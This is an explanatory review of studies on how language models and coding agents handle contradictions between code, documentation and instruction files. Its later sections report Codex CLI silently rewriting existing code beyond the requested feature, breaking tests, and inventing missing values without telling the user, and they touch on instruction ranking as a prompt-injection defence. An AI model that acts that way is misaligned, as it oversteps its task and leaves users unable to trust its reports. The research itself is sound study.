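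GPT-4o reported fewer contradictions as they became subtler. Ulfat and colleagues add that it also described them less accurately, with the average similarity in meaning between its descriptions and a correct summary of the fault falling from 0.58 to 0.26. But that average counted responses that reported no conflict as zero, and it fell roughly in proportion to the detection rate. GPT-4o may therefore have described the subtle conflicts it did report about as well as the more obvious ones.

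Opus's results barely changed with the strength of the fault, and its descriptions stayed close to the correct summaries, with average similarities of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.80. It usually identified the contradiction but lost marks because it listed only the Javadoc, and not the code, as an affected source, which counts as a miss under the strict criterion.

A programmer using GPT-4o would often get no warning of the contradiction. Opus would give a warning that described it well, but that warning might lead the programmer to edit the wrong file or to rewrite correct documentation to match a bug.

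### Trust in documentation or difficulty with code

"Trust in documentation" could mean two different things. A model might rely on the Javadoc instead of reading the code, and so miss code faults, as the models in TRACE often did. Or it might read both and treat the Javadoc as the standard the code must meet. Such a model should be good at catching code faults, because it would treat any departure from the Javadoc as a bug.

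In TRACE, models that noticed a conflict between code and its Javadoc were, if anything, more inclined to doubt the Javadoc. No model consistently ranked faulty code as less reliable, and Opus tended to blame the Javadoc. These results give little support to the idea that models treat the Javadoc as the standard for judging code.

It is harder to tell whether the models were using the Javadoc as a substitute for the code or simply struggling to read the code. The error in a false Javadoc is written in plain words, so a reader can sometimes catch it without looking at the code, as when the Javadoc for a method named `getHighestPrice` says it returns the lowest price. A code fault may be a single changed character whose effect the reader has to work out. Models could therefore miss more code faults even if they trusted both sources equally.

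Ulfat and colleagues also attribute much of the difference between models to how well each one understands code. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, but DeepSeek's fit less well. DeepSeek detected 80% of subtle contradictions, which suggests that it could follow the code, but its detection dropped considerably when only the code had changed. The researchers accept that code understanding doesn't explain everything.

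A fairer comparison would create the same disagreement from each side. With the discount function, it could look like this:

| Version | Documentation | Condition in the code | Orders on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | "orders of 100 or more" | `total >= 100` | none |
| Documentation fault | "orders over 100" | `total >= 100` | exactly 100 |
| Code fault | "orders of 100 or more" | `total > 100` | exactly 100 |

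In both faulty versions, the sources differ on a single order value, and a model has to read the same comparison to detect the mismatch. If it still caught the documentation fault more often, the size of the fault couldn't be the reason. TRACE doesn't pair its faults this way. It applies the label "subtle" separately to documentation and to code, so a subtle code fault may not be as easy to find as a subtle documentation fault.

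The design uses each model's results on unaltered bundles as its baseline, which establishes that false alarms don't account for the asymmetry. It also separates detecting a conflict from identifying which source is wrong. It leaves open why models miss so many code faults when the Javadoc is plausible.

In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) came closer to the missing control by keeping the fault the same and changing the text around it. They put single-line faults into 1,307 Python and Java programs, told ten models what each program was meant to do, and asked which line was wrong. Whenever a model found the fault, they changed things that don't affect the program's behaviour, such as comments, names and code that never runs, then asked again. In 78% of these cases, the model no longer found the fault.

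In one example, the program was supposed to place queens on a chessboard so that none could attack another, but one loop stopped a row too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the faulty line. The researchers then renamed the main function `howManyQueens` and the variable `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment saying that the function counted the queens on the board. Although the prompt still stated the program's real purpose, Sonnet then blamed a different line that had no error.

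The fault itself was no harder to find the second time, so misleading text can hide a code fault that a model is able to find. This gives some support to the idea that models rely on the text instead of reading the code. But inserting code that never runs, and so makes no false claims, also cut average accuracy to about 20%, so much of the loss looks like distraction. The researchers also retested only the programs that a model had got right the first time, so some of the loss may come from lucky first answers that the model didn't repeat.

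### When nobody asks for an audit

TRACE asked its models to audit, but users who want a new feature or a set of tests rarely ask for an audit. These models would probably flag conflicts less often unprompted than they did in TRACE, given the gap between checking and solving in the tax experiment. They may also raise fewer false alarms.

Studies have also looked at how models handle faulty code in a more ordinary task, writing unit tests. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and checks the result against an expected value. To write a useful test, the model must base that value on what the code *should* do. If it bases the value on what buggy code actually does, the test will pass despite the bug.

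*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured this with 318 Java methods containing real bugs that developers had later fixed. One method was meant to compare two pieces of text by their contents, but the buggy version returned "not equal" for the same text stored in two different types of Java object. A model that saw the buggy version wrote a test expecting that result.

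The researchers called a test misguided if it passed on the buggy code and failed on the fixed code. They used 11 models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models wrote an average of 138 misguided tests each when given the buggy code, about 4% of their output, compared with 16 when given the fixed code. The number of tests that exposed the bug fell from 304 with the fixed code to 104 with the buggy code.

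Here the models accepted the code, which doesn't fit well with any theory that they generally defer to documentation. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested this conflict more directly by giving models a correct description of the task alongside either correct or incorrect code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80.4% of the tests the models wrote were right when the code was correct and 57.1% when it wasn't. The correct description didn't fully offset the effect of the faulty code.

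Zhao and colleagues also had each model write a docstring describing what the method was meant to do, then supplied it together with the buggy code. This barely helped. The average number of misguided tests went from 138 to 146, and the number of bug-exposing tests rose from 104 to 122. Replacing the code with the docstring helped much more, even though the models wrote the docstrings after reading the buggy code and some repeated its bug. Misguided tests fell to 113 and bug-exposing tests rose to 187.

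Better understanding of code didn't prevent the problem. Reasoning models wrote misguided tests more often than the others (4.6% of their output, against 2.9%). Models that wrote more bug-exposing tests from fixed code also tended to write more misguided ones from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two counts. This is probably because a model that traces code accurately also reproduces its bugs accurately. The same skill that helped models notice something was wrong in TRACE can lead them to record wrong behaviour as correct when they write tests.

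This can be the right reading of the task. Programmers sometimes want tests that record what the code does now, so they notice if a later change alters it, and older test generators work this way. A request to write tests doesn't make clear whether the user wants this kind.

Some models seem to make little use of documentation. *Documentation vs. Code Patterns* (Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim, 2026) examines three systems that predict whether a Java test should expect an exception, the error signal a method gives when something goes wrong. Javadocs often list these exceptions in lines marked `@throws`. Deleting those lines lowered accuracy by at most 0.54 percentage points, even among methods that had them. One system's correct predictions often changed after the researchers replaced three or four tokens, many of them line breaks. These were small, specially trained models, so the result is weak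 evidence about Opus or GPT-5.2, and the researchers removed true statements instead of adding false ones. But it shows that a model can score well on a task where documentation should help without depending on what the documentation states.

A test that accepts buggy output as correct is also hard to spot afterwards. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which writing tests from faulty code cut the share of faults they detected from 25% to about 14%. It also notes that researchers typically judge test generators by whether the tests pass and how much of the changed code they run. A test with the bug written into its expected value scores well on both measures.

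## Models asked to search for inconsistent documentation

Models often accept faulty code as correct when they write tests for it. When asked to find contradictions between code and documentation, they can make the opposite mistake and report problems in functions whose documentation is correct.

### Flagging almost every function

Xu and colleagues used their tool DocPrism to estimate that 11% of documented functions contain a contradiction. While building it, they started with a simple prompt that gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a function with its documentation and asked it to identify "any inconsistencies or information mismatches". The model flagged at least 90% of the functions in each of four programming languages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91% even with a more careful prompt.

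Many of the reports were under-promises, where the code does something that the documentation leaves out. Suppose the docstring of the discount function correctly read "Applies a 10% discount to orders of 100 or more." A model could still flag it for omitting what happens to smaller orders. In a real C++ project, a function moves to the start of a list before it reads an item, and the model flagged the documentation for leaving out the move. Someone who only wants to call the function doesn't need to know this.

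In the models' defence, an undocumented detail is arguably an "information mismatch", so they were doing what the prompt asked. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a prompt that defined the kinds of inconsistency, made the model quote and explain each conflict, and told it not to report under-promises. They compared the prompts on 52 Python functions that two people had already checked by hand:

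| Method | Functions flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 94% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Definitions, explanations and an instruction to omit under-promises | 98% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| DocPrism | 14% | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent functions that the model flags. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

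The model flagged more functions with the longer prompt, which told it to overlook brevity, than with the plain one. Under-promises fell from 72% of the reported problems to 28%, but only 10% of the reported problems were real. So normal brevity accounts for much of the over-flagging under the plain prompt, but the model flagged other things under the longer one.

Both prompts caught every inconsistent function, but only because they flagged nearly every function. A flagged function was therefore about as likely to be inconsistent as one picked at random.

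### How DocPrism cut the flags

DocPrism has the model fill in a form. The model first summarises the documentation and the code. It then answers a yes-or-no question about each kind of inconsistency and gives details of any it finds. The last question is whether the documentation leaves some of the code unmentioned. An ordinary program then deletes everything the model wrote under that question and shows the user the rest.

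The model can still report that documentation is too brief, but it now has a separate place to do so. Xu and colleagues argue that this works because the model only has to answer the question it is given, without also applying a set of definitions. Results from an intermediate version, in which the model listed problems freely and then labelled each one, support this explanation. Deleting the problems labelled as under-promises reduced the share of flagged functions only to 48%, partly because the model had labelled some under-promises as contradictions.

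The 52 functions are a small sample. DocPrism flagged 14% of them, or about seven, and five of those were actually inconsistent, so one or two different verdicts would change the scores noticeably. But the drop in flagging also appeared on the full set of 1,991 functions, where DocPrism flagged 17% and GPT-4.1 flagged 17% to 24% when it filled in the same form.

On the full set, 63% of the functions the model flagged were inconsistent. In almost half of the false reports, the model had misread the code or the documentation. About another third arose because the model saw only one function at a time. For example, one function's documentation says it prints bug information, which the code gets by calling another function, `info()`. The model couldn't see the code of `info()`, so it reported a possible inconsistency.

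A model that does well on artificial examples may do poorly on real code. Xu and colleagues also tested C4RLLaMA, which other researchers had trained for this task. On a standard dataset that creates inconsistencies by pairing old documentation with newer code, 83% of the flags in a hand-checked sample were correct. When tested on 500 real Java functions, C4RLLaMA flagged all of them, and 8% of the flags in a sample were correct.

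### What false alarms cost

At the strict rates that Ulfat and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.6, false alarms would outnumber real finds in a typical project. A model that caught more of the errors would have the same problem. Suppose that it caught 90% of the inconsistent pairs, instead of Opus's 78%, and still wrongly flagged 15% of the sound ones. For 1,000 pairs, of which 11% are inconsistent, the result would be:

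| | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 110 | 90% | 99 |
| Sound pairs | 890 | 15% | about 134 |

Only 43% of the flags are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of inconsistent pairs, *r* the share of them that the model catches and *f* the share of sound pairs that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Even a model that found all 110 inconsistent pairs would raise 134 false alarms. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only 11 of the 890 consistent pairs, or about 1.2%.

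Someone has to check each flag, which took Xu and colleagues 5 to 15 minutes per function, often because they had to read other parts of the project. At that rate, checking the 134 false alarms would take between 11 and 34 hours. If a model flagged 94% of the functions, its user would still have to read nearly all of them, which would take at least 78 hours.

Few people would keep this up. Xu and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which developers stop reading a tool's warnings and eventually stop using it. They then miss the 99 real errors and are no better informed than if the model had flagged nothing. A user who instead believes every warning may rewrite documentation or code that was correct.

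### How the wording of the request changes the verdict

Kiecker and colleagues found that a model's judgment of the same function could depend on how they framed the question. They tested GPT-4.1 mini on the Java function whose documentation wrongly describes its text matching as "case insensitive". When they asked whether there was an inconsistency, the model usually answered with a clear no and discussed the function's general structure. When they asked whether the code and documentation were consistent, it sometimes said they weren't. One of those answers gave the right reason, because the model had correctly guessed how a function it couldn't see would behave.

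Kiecker and colleagues then asked the model both questions about 71 functions with documentation errors that developers had later corrected, and about the corrected versions. When asked about consistency, the model caught 67% of the errors and wrongly flagged 58% of the corrected versions. When asked about inconsistency, it caught 54% and wrongly flagged 42%. They concluded from the model's explanations that asking about consistency drew its attention to style and omissions, such as missing error handling, while asking about inconsistency made it look for a particular wrong word or line.

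The effect of the wording wasn't consistent, so a user can't rely on the second question to be safer. When the researchers added several hundred other sound functions, the second question had the higher false alarm rate, 53% against 42% for the first.

The corrected versions also show whether the model flagged a faulty function because of its error. If it did, it should accept the function once the error is corrected. With the question about consistency, the model accepted the corrected versions of only 26% of the faulty functions it had flagged, and with the other question, 37%. It flagged both versions of the rest, so it was probably objecting to something else, which makes a flag on a faulty function weak evidence that the model detected the error.

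Asking for explanations and repairs can make over-flagging worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another added an explanation, and the longest also asked the model to explain and fix any code it rejected. The more detailed prompts led to more misjudgements. With the longest prompt, the models gave their verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not have influenced it. Mentioning faults and fixes in the prompt was probably enough to cause the extra misjudgements.

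*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes the same bias towards assuming a defect exists, and notes that models then made unnecessary and incorrect changes to working code. Its remedy resembles DocPrism's form. The model first lists what the code is required to do and then checks the code against each item, which leaves less room for objections about style.

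Giving models something specific to look for may also protect them from false text. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that misleading comments barely changed how well eight models detected vulnerabilities when asked to find them.

### Running the code

Researchers can ask a model to compare documentation with what the code does when run, rather than with the code itself. *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) used a conventional program to run Java functions and record the results as tests. In one example, a function was supposed to extract the package name `"line"` from `"line.separator"`, but a planted bug made it return `"ine"`, and the test recorded that as the expected value.

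METAMON gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the documentation and the test, but not the code, and had it label the test correct, incorrect or undecidable. It also had the model label a reversed test, which stated that the result was *not* `"ine"`. A model that interprets the documentation correctly should give the two tests opposite labels, while one that tends to accept any statement would label both correct. METAMON ran each query five times and combined the answers into a score from −1 to 1, so that answers of "correct" to both versions cancelled out.

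Without the reversed question, a negative score was no better than chance at identifying a wrong test. The "undecidable" option also helped, since documentation often doesn't specify what a particular input should produce. Most scores were exactly zero, either because the model had called everything undecidable or because its answers cancelled out.

When METAMON flagged every test with a negative score, its precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.48. Flagging only scores of −0.4 or lower raised precision to 0.93 but cut recall to 0.20. Precision was this high partly because half of the 9,482 tests in this experiment were wrong. If only 11% were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, the precision of 0.72 would fall to about 0.24.

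Some of METAMON's confident mistakes look like rationalisation. One incorrect test stated that comparing one half with one third gives −1, meaning that one half is smaller. In one answer, the model accepted the test on the grounds that one half is less than one third. The researchers attributed this to poor mathematical reasoning, and GPT-4 did better on such cases. It is hard to tell from the model's explanation alone whether it got the arithmetic wrong or produced a false reason to fit the test.

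CASCADE, a tool that Kiecker and colleagues built, works in the other direction by having a model write tests from the documentation and then running them on the existing code. For the function with the "case insensitive" error, a suitable test expects "HELLO world!" to count as starting with "hello", and the real function fails it. The model doesn't need to see the code that compares the letters, because the computer runs it.

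A failed test could also mean that the model misread the documentation. CASCADE therefore has the model write a new version of the function from the documentation alone, and runs the tests on that too. It reports an inconsistency only if some test fails on the existing code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse. CASCADE ignores tests that fail on both versions, because they are probably wrong.

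| Method | Errors caught | Precision, half inconsistent | Precision, 10% inconsistent | Corrected version accepted, for errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking if they are consistent | 67% | 0.53 | 0.15 | 26% |
| Asking if there is an inconsistency | 54% | 0.56 | 0.10 | 37% |
| CASCADE | 21% | 0.88 | 0.39 | 87% |

CASCADE's flags are far more reliable, but it misses almost four errors in five. Often the tests didn't compile, or none of them covered the behaviour that the documentation got wrong. CASCADE also loses errors in its second check, which involves writing a new version of the function. With only the first set of test results, it caught 41 of the 71 errors and raised 27 false alarms on the corrected versions. The second check reduced these to 15 errors caught and 2 false alarms. Kiecker and colleagues let users switch off this check, which may suit a team that would rather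 read false alarms than miss an error.

Even CASCADE's precision fell to 0.39 when only a tenth of the functions were inconsistent, although it wrongly flagged only about 4% of the consistent ones. Some false alarms remained because the model, given vague documentation, made the same wrong assumption in both the tests and the new code, so the two agreed.

Kiecker and colleagues also ran CASCADE on current open-source projects, mostly with an older model. In the nine projects where it found something, it flagged 74 of 7,756 functions. Thirty of the flags were correct, and the researchers considered 13 serious enough to report. Developers have fixed 10 of those.

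In some of these cases the documentation was right and the code was wrong. In one, a C# function was supposed to return a random whole number between two limits, but it crashed when the lower limit was very high. A test can expose such a fault even if a model would miss it when reading, as the models in TRACE often did.

Another case shows that a filter like DocPrism's can discard mismatches that matter. The documentation for a Rust function said that it set a value, but didn't mention that it also returned the difference between the new value and the old one. A programmer would expect it to return the new value, so the omission could easily have misled someone. DocPrism is designed to discard such omissions, called under-promises.

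A narrower search leaves even less to the model's judgement. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, searched the Linux kernel for comments mentioning functions that no longer exist. Conventional software checks whether a function of that name is still in the code. A model then helps work out which function the comment referred to, what became of it, and how to repair the comment. One comment mentioned a function that developers had removed in April 2010, and the code beside the comment could no longer run.

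The search found 869 such references. The researchers submitted 75 repairs, and the kernel's maintainers had accepted 50 of them by the time the paper appeared. This method can't find comments that name an existing function but describe it wrongly. But a function either exists or doesn't, so a model is less likely to mistake a brief comment for an incorrect one.

### Offering "inconsistent" as an answer

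Models can also miss contradictions that the prompt invites them to report. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models contradictory directions between fictional places and asked where one place lay in relation to another. The prompt told the models to answer northeast, northwest, southeast or southwest, or "INCONSISTENT" if they detected contradictory information.

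On 380 questions, GPT-4o reported the contradiction 15% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini reported it 98.95% of the time. The older reasoning model o1-mini scored 91%, DeepSeek-R1 58%, and Llama 3 8B 9%, the lowest. All the directions were contradictory, so the scores don't measure how often a model would answer "INCONSISTENT" when nothing was wrong.

GPT-4o may have failed because it couldn't do the calculation, in which case its low score is weak evidence about its willingness to flag contradictions. To find the contradiction, a model has to add up a long chain of steps such as "5 units east and 2 units north". In a related test with consistent chains, GPT-4o got more than 70% of the relations wrong, while o4-mini made almost no mistakes. The three models that noticed the most contradictions also made the fewest errors on the consistent chains, and they ranked in the same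 order on both tests.

Inability can't fully explain why models don't flag contradictions, though. The reasoning models in the tax experiment could also return a null value, but they rarely did so for contradictions they could find when asked. Lin and colleagues listed contradiction as a possible answer, which is a stronger hint to check for one than allowing a null value. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to tell how much the hint mattered.

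Models asked directly about contradictions can still miss most of them rather than over-flag. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, gave models sets of ordinary prose documents and asked whether they contained conflicting information. With a basic prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet was right 90% of the time when it reported a conflict, but it found only 30% of the conflicts. Step-by-step reasoning raised that share to 57%, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 54% to 20%.

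Llama 3.3 70B is a close relative of the model that flagged more than 90% of functions in Xu and colleagues' study, so a fixed tendency to be suspicious or trusting can't easily explain both results. The results may differ because the models were checking different kinds of material. Code always contains details that its documentation omits, which gives a model something to report about almost any function. Two prose documents on the same subject can leave out different things without either seeming wrong.

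## Coding agents that follow outdated instruction files

The models in the earlier experiments read code or documents and gave an answer. Coding agents also edit project files, and they begin each session by reading an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to record how to test the project, where its parts are and which conventions its code follows. When a line goes out of date, every session starts with the same false statement until someone corrects it.

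Teams seldom update these files. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed after being added. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an automatic checker on the instruction files of 356 public repositories. In 23.0% of them, it flagged possible references to code that no longer exists. The true share with outdated instructions could be lower, because some flags may be wrong, or higher, because the checker can't detect outdated conventions.

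The makers of coding agents also have outdated instruction files. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the repository of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

### Forty projects with a conflict built in

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the existing code follow different conventions. For example, the file might contain the line "Use print() for progress messages", while every existing module sends its messages to a logging system:

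```python
logger.info("received %d of %s", quantity, sku)
```

The agent had to add a feature. The request described what the feature should do but didn't mention conventions, so the agent had to choose between conventions four or five times while writing the code. These choices came from 16 categories, including how to store amounts of money and how to signal errors. In each category, the file and the code swapped conventions in some projects, so in other projects the file prescribed logging and the code used `print`. A model that ignored both the file and the existing code and followed its own preferences would therefore match the file about half the time.

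The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project four times, twice without changes and twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for 320 runs in total. A script classified the agents' choices, and another model checked whether each final reply mentioned a conflict.

Without the extra sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the instruction file and 4.2% matched the code. The rest matched neither. The two agents made similar choices but handled the conflict very differently:

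| Without the extra sentence | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Runs that named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 |

Claude Code almost always told the user about the conflict and then followed the file anyway. One reply listed four existing modules that "still use logging" and other conventions, "which go against CLAUDE.md". It had detected the mismatch but treated the code as wrong. In TRACE, models that noticed a conflict were, if anything, more inclined to doubt the documentation. But the TRACE prompt told models to treat no source as authoritative, whereas Claude Code's software tells the model to obey the instruction file.

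Codex CLI followed the file without mentioning the conflict in 60 of its 80 runs. In the other 20, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. One of these projects was a task board that defined its columns in an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) called `Column`. AGENTS.md specified plain text constants, so the agent replaced the enumeration, and the project's original tests failed because `Column` was missing.

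The original tests failed in 17 of the 20 rewrites. The researchers restored those tests after each run, undoing any edits the agent had made to them, so the failures show that code written for the old version would stop working, but not necessarily that the agent's version was broken in itself. Nobody had asked for that change, and Codex CLI told the user about the conflict in at most two of those runs.

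### Why the file might outrank the code

Xu and Wu explain the agents' behaviour in three steps.

Instruction files often describe the code in the form of commands. For example, "Use print() for progress messages" describes what the code did when someone wrote that line. If the code later stops using print() for those messages, the description becomes false, but the line still reads as a command.

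Second, the agent's software presents the file to the model as instructions. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message, ahead of the task, and introduces it with a notice that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that the model must follow them exactly. Codex CLI also puts AGENTS.md in a user message and marks its contents as instructions. The model sees the existing code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file.

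Third, developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output to defend against prompt injection. As a result, models working in these projects also prioritize the outdated line over the code that contradicts it.

This would explain why noticing the conflict changed Claude Code's behavior so little. An agent that treats the line as an order doesn't need to check whether it still describes the code accurately. It can report that the code breaks the rule and keep following the rule anyway.

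The third step is the weakest. Developers designed the ranking for cases where two instructions compete, such as a user's request and a command in a web page. A line of code like `logger.info(...)` doesn't tell the agent to do anything, so the ranking doesn't apply to it. The account must also assume that training makes models discount evidence in tool output. That is plausible, but Xu and Wu's experiment doesn't test it separately.

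Both agents followed the file more often than not in 14 of the 16 categories, but Claude Code followed it in fewer than half of the choices about money and configuration. The file's position and rank were the same in every category, so they don't explain these exceptions. Perhaps the agent gave more weight to the code where a mismatch could cause errors, such as when a new module stored amounts in dollars and the existing ones expected cents.

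### What the developers' rules tell models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, supports part of this account. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority, from OpenAI's fixed rules down through developers and users to tool output, which has "No Authority". OpenAI describes this chain of command as a way of deciding which instructions apply. It doesn't directly settle which description of a project is accurate, which fits the doubt about the third step.

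The *Model Spec* also gives AGENTS.md as an example of tool output that can gain authority. It assumes that a user who asks for a new feature wants the agent to follow AGENTS and README files "as well as relevant code comments". The user's request can therefore give some authority to both files and comments, so instruction files don't simply outrank everything else an agent reads in a project.

OpenAI's published rules also don't require an agent to obey a stale line. An instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects that it is mistaken. The agent should ask before following an instruction in tool output that might be unintended and could have serious side effects. In less risky cases, it should make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption" in its final answer. Claude Code came closer to this than OpenAI's own agent, Codex CLI, which usually flagged nothing. OpenAI acknowledges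 that its released models don't yet fully follow the rules, so the rules are better evidence of what the company intends than of what its training has achieved. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company has since updated the rules, on August 18, 2026, to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on fixed rules than on factors for the model to weigh, so that it can respond well in situations that rules would fail to anticipate. It names Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users as the "principals" whose interests Claude has to balance. An instruction file normally expresses what a user or operator wanted, which is a reason to follow it. But a model that exercised judgement could also conclude that a line was out of date and that its author would no longer want it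 followed. The notice that Claude Code attaches to CLAUDE.md leaves much less room for this because it tells the model to follow the file exactly.

Xu and Wu argue that the notice isn't necessary for the effect, because Codex CLI has no such text and followed the file even more often. This shows that a model can defer to the file without the notice, but the notice may still affect Claude, since the two agents run different models. Repeating the Claude Code runs without the notice would show whether it does.

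### The one-sentence remedy

The extra sentence told the agent to follow the existing code whenever it conflicted with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. It went into the user-level instruction file, which applies to all of a user's projects. The project's own file was unchanged.

With the sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% overall. Claude Code reached 94.4%, up from 7.5%, and Codex CLI reached 88.3%, up from 0.8%. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, neither rewrote existing code, and every run passed the tests. The agents also made slightly fewer tool calls.

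These results show that the agents could detect the conflicts and work out the code's conventions well enough to copy them. Codex CLI's earlier silence therefore didn't come from an inability to see the problem, just as the models in the tax experiment could find contradictions when asked. The sentence also appeared before the project's file in the same message, so it didn't prevail by being the last thing the agent read.

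Xu and Wu think the result supports their account. The sentence is given as an instruction, so it can carry as much weight as the project's file, and it specifically covers this kind of disagreement.

But other explanations predict the same improvement. An agent might have followed the file because it assumed the team planned to change the code, and the sentence would correct that assumption. Or it might have paid little attention to the style of the existing code, and the sentence would direct it there. A capable agent should follow a clear instruction about which source to use, whatever its reason for choosing the other one before.

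The sentence also combines two requests, one about which source to follow and one to report inconsistencies. The first must have made most of the difference for Claude Code, because the agent was already reporting the conflict in nearly every run and following the file anyway. For Codex CLI, the second may also have mattered, by making the agent compare the sources before writing anything.

A better test of the ranking would keep the wording the same and change only where the agent reads it. The line about `print` could go in an ordinary file that the agent has to open, and a description of the code's convention could go in the user's message. If the ranking is the cause, the agent's choices should reverse.

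### A written standard that arrived as tool output

An earlier experiment came close to running half of that test. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a project with ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md. The existing code contradicted either four or all ten of the rules. The agent's software didn't load STYLE.md automatically, so the agent had to open the file to read it, just as it did with the code.

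In all 39 trials, the agents followed the written standard on every decision where it conflicted with the existing code. The trials covered three models in one coding agent, plus a second agent with different software. In some trials, the researchers put good practice in the standard and bad practice in the code, and in others they did the reverse. When the standard prescribed the worse practice, the agents stored money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, even though the existing code used whole cents.

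So agents can follow a written rule over the code even when the rule isn't given to them as an instruction. This doesn't refute Xu and Wu's account, because the tasks told the agents to reread STYLE.md, and telling an agent to consult a document gives that document some authority. But it does mean that the position of the text explains less of the effect. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the standard's authority, its being written in prose, or the order in which the agent reads things.

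They then compared three versions of the project, with ten trials each, and counted how often the agents wrote the better form:

| What the agent had | Decisions written the better way |
|---|---|
| Code showing the better form, and a standard that agreed | 100% |
| Code showing the better form, and no standard | 33% |
| Code showing the better form, and a standard prescribing the worse one | 0% |

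The last row shows that an agent with no standard did better than one with a wrong standard. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore recommend deleting an outdated conventions file if nobody is going to correct it.

In the middle row, no written rule competed with the code, yet the agents copied its convention only a third of the time. They seem to take rather little guidance from the style of existing code unless told to. The instruction file's advantage in Xu and Wu's projects may therefore come partly from the code's weak influence on the agents. Xu and Wu didn't test the agents without an instruction file, so their experiment can't show how many of the 649 choices would have matched the code without one.

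Mohammadi and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that agents forget or lose track of one source in a long session. They stated sixteen rules once and then gave the agent up to 96 unrelated tasks. The agent obeyed every rule throughout without rereading them, which makes this explanation unlikely.

The same study suggests that Codex CLI may habitually stay silent about problems, not just those in instruction files. The researchers deleted information that a task required and recorded whether the agent said it couldn't proceed. Claude Code said so in all eight runs with Claude Opus and in two of eight with Claude Sonnet. Codex CLI, running GPT-5, never did, and instead invented values and continued. Missing information isn't the same as false information, and eight runs are few, but in both experiments Codex CLI finished the job without telling the user what was wrong.

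### When the file may be ahead of the code

An instruction file can also contradict the code because the team hasn't finished changing the code. Suppose developers agree to replace `print` with logging. They might add "Use logging for progress messages" to the file on the first day and convert the old modules over the next six months. During that time, the file correctly describes how to write new code, and an agent that copied the existing modules would create more code to convert.

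The wording of the line doesn't show whether it is out of date or describes where the project is heading. Xu and Wu call their files stale, but they wrote each conflict into the project, so no file went out of date. Claude Code's remark that some modules "still use logging" fits the assumption that the file described the project's direction. On that assumption, it was sensible to follow the file and mention the older modules, since the agent had nobody to ask.

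This defence doesn't explain all of the results. Teams are much more likely to move from `print` to logging than the reverse, but the projects included both changes in nearly equal numbers. If agents had followed the file only where it described a plausible improvement, they would have matched it in roughly half of their choices, not 90%. The agents in Mohammadi and colleagues' study went along with a change from storing money as whole cents to storing it as floating-point numbers, which few teams would plan. The agents seem to have mostly followed the file without considering whether the change made sense.

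The defence is weakest for the rewrites. Even if a team plans to convert its old modules, a request for one new feature doesn't give the agent permission to convert them all, let alone to break existing tests without mentioning it.

The added sentence tells the agent to follow the code even when the instruction file is newer, so during a planned change the agent will write code in the old style. Xu and Wu tested only projects where they treated the file as the outdated source. The second half of the sentence limits the damage by telling the agent to report the inconsistency, so the user can correct it.

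Xu and Wu suggest a more selective approach, in which developers train models to separate rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and nothing in the code could make it false. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, which an agent can check against the code. Many lines are harder to classify. "Use print() for progress messages" could be either, which is why a planned change and a stale file look alike.

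### Three stale lines from real projects

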